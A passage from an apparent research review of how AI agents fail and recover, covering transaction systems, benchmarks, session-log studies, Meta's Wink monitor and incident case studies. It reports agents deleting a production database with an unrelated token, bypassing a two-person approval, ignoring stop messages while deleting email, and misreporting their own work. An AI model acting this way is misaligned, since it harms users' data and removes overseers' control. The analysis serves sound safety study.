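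In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four models working alone (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1) on four planning problems. In one, a late flight forced a new schedule for a family dinner, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. This failure supports having an outside check on an agent's plans. But because the tests only involved planning, they provide little evidence about cancelling real bookings and none that an agent can get its money back.

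Compensation also has limits that testing cannot remove. A hotel may charge a fee for a cancelled room, and somebody may have acted on a wrong database entry before the agent corrected it. The cancelling step can itself fail. An email may have no cancelling step, since a later apology does not make the recipient forget what they read.

### Holding actions back until the end

A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. Two research systems use this idea to delay actions that an agent can't undo.

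*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into three main classes. It carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds local changes that can wait and applies them at the end. It also holds irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the whole transaction is ready, and meanwhile returns a message to the agent that the action is queued.

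They tested it on customer-service tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and made each tool call fail with 30% probability. A run counted as a clean success only if it finished the task without leftover or duplicate effects. In a separate test, a failure occurred before each of 500 emails was due to be sent, and they counted how many were sent anyway.

| Method | Clean successes with faults | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
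|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 0–7% | 400 |
| No transaction | 0–7% | 500 |

Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoints completed 16. Atomix sent no wrong emails, but replaying a run from a checkpoint sent some, and the saga could not take back emails it had already sent. Two other methods also sent no wrong emails once Mohammadi and colleagues had adapted them to the email tool, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The comparison used simplified versions of each method that the researchers built themselves.

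This protection depends on a person putting every tool in the right class. In a test that deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. The protection is also weaker when a transaction has two irreversible actions, because Atomix must release one before the other. If the payment goes through and the confirmation email then fails permanently, Atomix can only record what happened. Holding an action back also delays its result, so an agent that needs the payment's receipt number for its next step would have to wait.

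*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent work on a shadow copy of its files and holds actions that affect outside systems in an outbox. Before making anything permanent, Cordon checks the task as a whole against a set of rules. For example, a message to a chat channel may look harmless until the system traces its contents back to a log file that contained a secret key.

In 45 risky workflows run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an unprotected agent always did something harmful. Cordon prevented the harm in all 45, while methods modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14. Chen, Dong and colleagues wrote these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar risk. For example, an agent might pay an ordinary sum to the wrong supplier without breaking any rule.

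A smaller test compared Cordon with Git on five scripted mistakes, each repeated three times, with no language model involved. Cordon discarded the shadow copy in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the trials, partly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. Adding a command that deletes those files raised the result to 12 of 15. In the other three, Git did not restore changed file permissions. Deleting every untracked file is also dangerous in ordinary use, since some may belong to the user.

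### When the connection breaks around a change

Even a well-designed transaction has to send the payment eventually, and the connection can break at that moment. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, published in October, tested agents on simulated services for payments, databases, cloud computing and other business tasks. Each run with a fault had a partner run without it, using the same random seed. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds in pair i without the fault, and Fᵢ be 1 if it succeeds with the fault. Then

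recovery given competence = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

This measure leaves out pairs where the agent failed the task even without the fault. In the main study, the fault was that the outside service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small models from 2024, succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs without the fault. They recovered in 1,124 of the 2,406 corresponding pairs, or 46.7%.

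With plain retrying, the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% of the pairs they could otherwise complete, compared with 43% for the Llama models. 66% of Gemini's runs produced a duplicate change, such as a second payment. These results are probably due more to retrying than to the models, because retrying automatically repeats the failed call.

The next table shows how much depends on timing. It gives recovery given competence for the two newer models on four workflows.

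| Recovery method | Fault before the change | During | After, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local record of attempted calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An agent can safely retry an action that failed before changing anything, but if the change may already have happened, the agent needs to check before retrying. Sagas have the same problem. They undo only the steps before the failed one, so they can miss a payment that went through without a confirmation.

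Faults during a change were the hardest to recover from. All the successes with these faults came from one cloud workflow, in which the agent could see that the new service was running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a workflow that used Git, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further attempts. An agent can't recover from a half-finished change, even one it can see, if it has no permitted way to complete or remove it.

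An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Only three of the 12 test workflows used services that supported these keys. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97% and duplicates disappeared. For this kind of fault, the design of the outside service can matter more than the agent. Woo and colleagues' warning about retrying payments would not apply to a service that supports these keys.

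UndoBench hardly tests undoing. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because an agent can't take a snapshot of a remote payment service. They left out sagas because these need cancelling steps prepared in advance, which the agents didn't have. Each run contains only one fault. The benchmark has just 12 workflows, so the percentages could change considerably if different workflows were chosen.

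### What happens when people use these mechanisms

In November 2026, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) surveyed public evidence on 50 systems: 26 coding scaffolds, 12 open-source systems for running long-lived agents, and 12 research systems. For each system and each of eight recovery mechanisms, it recorded whether anyone had publicly reported using the mechanism in a real run and whether that run recovered.

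He found such reports for 128 combinations of system and mechanism, all among the 38 systems in the first two groups. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other ten. The figure for the three mechanisms grouped in the table comes from subtracting the figures for the other mechanisms from the total.

| Mechanism | Real-use reports | Full recoveries |
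|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of the run | 25 | 7 |
| Retries (20), sandboxes (12) and checks on results (7) | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation of outside effects | 0 | – |

Some failures came from mechanisms that worked as designed. A user of Aider, a coding tool, ran its undo command after a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes to the repository. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. A Gemini CLI user asked for a new project and clicked "allow always" when a package installation got stuck. The agent then ran a command that deleted the contents of their home folders.

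Aider restored too much and Kilo Code too little, because neither tool defined "the agent's changes" the way the user did. The Gemini CLI user needed protection before the deletion, but the approval had already removed it. Resuming a session often failed for more ordinary reasons, such as old lock files that users had to delete by hand or settings that were not restored.

None of the 38 systems in use offered compensation for an agent's actions in outside systems. Two, Langflow and Letta, clean up their own records when a later step fails, but this does not cancel anything the agent did elsewhere. Three research systems had benchmark results for compensation. For 11 of the 12 research systems, Hapuarachchi found no public report of use in real work, so the strongest guarantees are still largely untested outside experiments.

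Hapuarachchi warns against reading the study's results as failure rates, and that includes the 26 out of 27 for checkpoints. For 98 of the 128 labels, the only user evidence was GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks and have no reason to file when a session resumes without trouble. The study also records only one outcome for each system and mechanism, so it does not count how often people used them.

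Language models also did the first round of labeling. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately graded the evidence and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Other model-run checks settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label himself. No second person repeated that work. A missing report also means only that his search did not find one. The user cases are still good evidence that undoing can itself cause damage, because each one shows a specific way it happened.

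### Why undoing suits new failures, and where it stops helping

Rollback doesn't require a list of failure types. In the website run, for example, a scaffold could have restored the original files without any rules for Git, empty replies or false premises. Learned recovery, by contrast, works best when the new problem resembles an old one. If the system holds payments and emails in an outbox, it can also cancel them whatever the type of failure, as long as someone notices the problem before it releases them.

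Somebody still has to notice the error before a rollback can begin, and in the website run the first error message came only at step 23. The scaffold must then choose how far back to go, which requires some of the diagnosis that rollback seemed to avoid. Returning to the start avoids that diagnosis but discards all correct work. Keeping the correct work requires finding where the error occurred, and AgentRx found the exact step in only about four in ten of the longer runs.

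A restored agent may also make the same mistake again. If it repeats the error with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of avoiding it at least once in k attempts is

1 − qᵏ

An agent that makes the error 30% of the time has a 97% chance of avoiding it at least once in three attempts, but an agent that makes it 95% of the time has only a 14% chance. Errors caused by bad luck and errors caused by a firm false belief therefore call for different responses, but rollback handles both the same way. The scaffold could keep a note about the failed attempt outside the checkpoint, but recording more than the fact that it failed requires a diagnosis.

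Rollback also needs a saved copy that the agent cannot destroy, which is why the loss of backups at PocketOS, a software company, was so serious. Once an action has affected something outside the machine, rollback's advantage for new failures mostly disappears. Compensation requires knowing what the agent did, whether it took effect, and which action would cancel it. Developers can prepare a way to cancel a hotel booking because they expect agents to book hotels, but they are much less likely to have prepared one for an action they didn't expect.

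## Failures and recoveries in deployed agents

The survey of recovery mechanisms in use relied mostly on complaints and had reports for 128 combinations of system and mechanism. Session logs and a company's own monitoring also cover ordinary working days, so they can show how often agents fail as well as how badly.

### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used agents in a code editor, such as Cursor, or in a terminal, such as Claude Code. The researchers looked for breakdowns revealed by developers correcting the agent or objecting.

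GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. On a second pass it kept 16,118. In many of the rejected episodes, the developer had shown no dissatisfaction or the log lacked the context needed to judge. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% as genuine.

| Form | What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
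| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misjudged the code or the system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
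| Overreach | Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

An episode can have several forms. In one constraint violation, a developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In a case of misread intent, a developer wanted numbered pages and the agent built infinite scrolling.

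The most common cause, at 36.5% of episodes, is failure to follow a clearly received instruction. Tang and colleagues assign this cause to 74% of constraint violations, but it adds little to that description. In another 26.9% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the log. The remaining causes are more useful to developers. Incomplete or ambiguous instructions account for 15.4% of episodes, and acting before gathering enough information accounts for 41% of wrong diagnoses. However, causes were hard to label. Two people gave exactly the same labels in 65% of a sample, and the model matched their agreed labels in 72%.

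False premises were the most common decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, but broken constraints are the most common failure here. This difference could arise even with the same agents. A benchmark task states its requirements once, while a developer adds rules along the way, such as not asking for confirmation, and can see at once when the agent breaks them. A false premise is harder to see in a conversation because the developer may notice only the faulty code that results.

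### Costs and corrections

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Five of those 11 affected systems outside the project, where rollback has no effect. In most of the 11, the agent exceeded its explicit authority, for example by finalising a release without approval. The labelling model matched people's severity labels only 64% of the time, so the split between these groups is approximate.

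Only 1,504 episodes (9.3%) show a resolution in the log. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% (about 45 episodes) the agent corrected itself.

The 3% figure leaves out errors that agents repaired before the developer objected, because an episode enters the data only if the developer objects. ReInBench includes such repairs, and its desktop agents recovered from about 55% of the errors it counted. In the session logs, self-correction was more common for execution errors. Agents corrected about one in five of the resolved ones themselves, probably because the shell usually returns an error message.

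### Problems that occur together, return or grow

To see which forms appear in the same session, Tang and colleagues calculated the lift of each pair:

lift(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means that two forms appear together as often as they would by chance if they were unrelated. Misread intent and overreach had a lift of 1.39, and faulty implementation and inaccurate self-reporting had a lift of 1.20. The second pair could form a compound failure, because a false claim of success hides the faulty code until somebody tests it. But the lift does not show that the false claim was about the faulty code. Long sessions also give every form more chances to appear, which raises most lifts.

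Constraint violations and faulty implementations appeared together 0.71 times as often as expected if they were independent (a lift of 0.71). Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that they are distinct kinds of failure. Some of the effect could come from pooling terminal and editor sessions. Constraint violations are more common in terminals and faulty implementations in editors, so the pooled lift could fall below 1 even if the two failures were unrelated within each setting.

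A session was also more likely to have an episode if the previous session in the same repository had at least one (51.9%, compared with 33.6% if it had none). Execution errors were the most persistent form. A wrong path or a missing program keeps causing errors until somebody fixes it. The other forms may persist only because some projects are difficult or some developers object more readily.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes. A problem's share can grow without the problem becoming more frequent. For example, if constraint violations stayed at 4 per 100 messages while all other episodes fell from 8 to 4, their share would rise from one third to one half.

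The share of constraint violations rose in both editors and terminals. The rise in inaccurate self-reporting was not statistically significant within either setting, so the growing number of terminal sessions may explain part of the overall rise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code more than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. That is plausible, but the models, tasks and users also changed over the period.

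### Automatic hints at Meta

Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, studied coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. They built their categories of problems from runs that users had marked "Dislike", then used language models to look for the same problems in about 42,900 randomly chosen runs. They found at least one problem in 29.2% of these runs.

| Problem | Share of runs |
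|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Runs with more than one problem were common. They made up at most 43% of the 12,499 affected runs, because those runs received 17,893 labels in total. They made up at least about 30%, because more than half of the runs that did not follow instructions also had another problem. The labelling models met a target of at least 80% precision, so up to one label in five may be a false alarm.

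A newer or larger model did not reduce every kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs against 18.7%), but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

Wink is a second model that reads the run every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds a short reminder visible to the agent but not the user. In one run, a user asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code on its own. The agent switched to the tool after a reminder to use it.

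In a 15-day test, Wink was active for a random half of the traffic. A language model judged 10,554 runs in which Wink had given hints. A problem counted as recovered if it did not return in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress.

| Problem | Recovered, runs with one hint | Recovered, runs with several hints |
|---|---|---|
| Loops and other reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool-call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
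| Departures from the user's request | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

Runs that needed several hints recovered less often, but this is weak evidence that combined problems are harder to repair. Several hints may all concern the same loop. Wink is also likely to give another hint when the first fails, so the runs with several hints include more of the cases that are hard to fix. The mix of problems matters less, because if these runs had contained the same mix as the others, their recovery rate would have been about 82%, still nine points lower.

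The 90.9% rate doesn't measure the effect of the hint either, because there is no matching rate for runs without one. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had recovered before a delayed hint arrived.

Wink's effect was smaller in randomised comparisons, which give a better estimate of it. In a separate trial, Wink found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and 15.1% when it also gave hints. In the 15-day test, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and developers intervened 4.2% less often per session. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink gave no hint, so its effect was probably larger in the sessions where it gave one. None of the measures shows whether agents completed more tasks.

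Researchers at Meta also read a sample of runs in which the agent did not recover. The agent ignored the hint in 37% of them and stopped too early in 22%. In 19%, the editor or a tool broke, which no hint could fix. Relying on hints is a weakness of this approach because a hint is one more instruction for an agent that may already be disregarding instructions.

### What incident catalogues contain

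In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied failures serious enough to reach the public. They selected 695 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database and sorted them into 12 modes. They classed an incident as "high autonomy" if the agent made and carried out decisions itself while the user only delegated, approved or watched.

| Mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
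|---|---|---|
| Agent went beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| Unclear that the user was dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| User could not easily pause or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Visible failure, but no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
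| User became dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
| Old permissions extended to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Attempt to stop or hand over did not work | 42 | 17 |
| No way to repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| User could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

Only 242 of the incidents (35%) were high-autonomy. Many of the others involved chatbots or voice assistants, such as an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am while its owner was away. The overall totals are therefore weak evidence about coding and web agents.

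The incidents have 1,142 failure-mode labels in total, or about 1.6 each, so at most 447 incidents (64%) involved more than one mode. Wang, Xiao and colleagues do not publish how often particular modes occurred together. High-autonomy incidents averaged 1.6 labels and the others 1.7, so greater autonomy did not come with more modes per incident. These averages also depend on how much detail the news reports gave.

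In 54 of the 60 incidents where people saw a failure but had no chance to stop it, the agent was acting with high autonomy. This fits the fact that such agents can finish a harmful action before returning control to the user. Wang, Xiao and colleagues caution that their counts do not measure how common any failure mode is in actual use.

### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database in about nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the hosting company, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

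The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The table separates what both companies confirm from what only one source supports.

| Link in the chain | Who supports it | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met mismatched credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume | Founder; Railway agrees that nobody asked for a deletion | Asking the developer |
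| It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task | Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine; the rest is the founder's account alone | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach |
| The token could delete volumes, although its purpose was to manage web domains | Railway confirms the broad access; the purpose is the founder's account alone | A token with narrower access |
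| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation alone | Looking up what used the volume |
| Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume at once, without confirmation | Both | A confirmation or a delay |
| Backups on the same volume disappeared with it | Founder; Railway says that the backups only looked unavailable | Backups stored elsewhere |

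The claim that the agent guessed about staging has the weakest support. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is no evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, when the record already showed what had happened, and could have written an equally fluent explanation if the real cause had been different. The reasoning it recorded before the command would be better evidence, but the post does not include it. The agent may have guessed, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to.

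Several of these links were dormant faults, in the older engineering sense. The token did no harm while it sat in a file, and a delete command that requires no confirmation does no harm until someone sends the wrong one. The agent's decision combined these faults into a compound failure. A token with fewer permissions or a delay before deletion would probably have prevented the loss, regardless of the agent's reasoning. But this is an interpretation of a single case, and an agent that found a weaker token might have searched for a stronger one.

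The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make clear which kind of token to choose. Both sides have an interest in how the incident is explained, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who work through agents.

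### How much data came back

By the time the founder's post appeared, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so accounts that rely on the post describe a loss of three months of data. PocketOS's customers had no record of who was collecting a car that Saturday, and the founder spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

That loss turned out to be temporary. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the founder of the company that lost the data announced its recovery on Sunday, 26 April. The founder and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently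 complete. Nobody has published an independent check of the restored records.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who set up none. The agent could not access those backups and played no part in the recovery. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

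Later summaries don't always include the recovery of the data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe the deleted database and backups and quote the agent's confession, but omit the recovery, which the AI Incident Database includes. Anyone who codes incidents from an early report could easily record the loss as permanent.

### Two incidents with a different chain

PocketOS had no approval step between the agent and the deletion, whereas Amazon required two people to approve a change to a live system. According to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed that rule in December 2025 while fixing a bug, using elevated access it had inherited from an engineer. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

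In the other incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She needed a stop command that worked whether or not the agent followed instructions. Better detection would have made no difference, because she already knew what was happening.

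### What field data and benchmarks can each show

Field records contain many failures that final-state checks miss, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to leave a file alone or falsely claiming to have run a check. They also contain combinations of failures that test designers may not have thought to include, such as a forgotten token combined with a missing delay and backups in the wrong place. New failures may therefore appear in field records before anyone builds a test for them.

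Incident catalogues can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well. Suppose a catalogue lists 40 harmful deletions one year and 80 the next. If the number of runs tripled, harmful deletions became less common per run even though the count doubled. Catalogues also over-represent severe cases and those covered in English-language news, and they rarely include near misses that companies handle internally.

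The session logs and Meta's monitoring do provide denominators for failure rates, but only for particular groups. Tang and colleagues studied developers who made their logs public, and Nanda and colleagues studied a single company with its own tools. The session logs also don't show when developers silently fix bad code. This undercounts some failures more than others, because developers are more likely to complain when an agent breaks a rule than when it introduces a small bug they can fix in seconds.

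Benchmark designers, unlike people studying deployed agents, can count every run and add or remove one fault at a time. But someone has to choose the tasks, and usually no developer objects partway through. Mistakes in a test environment also have no real consequences, so a benchmark cannot show how much an error would harm a company's customers.

Meta's randomised test combined some advantages of both. It was run during real use, and random assignment means that the hints rather than easier tasks probably caused the differences it found. It did not measure whether the developers ended up with working code.
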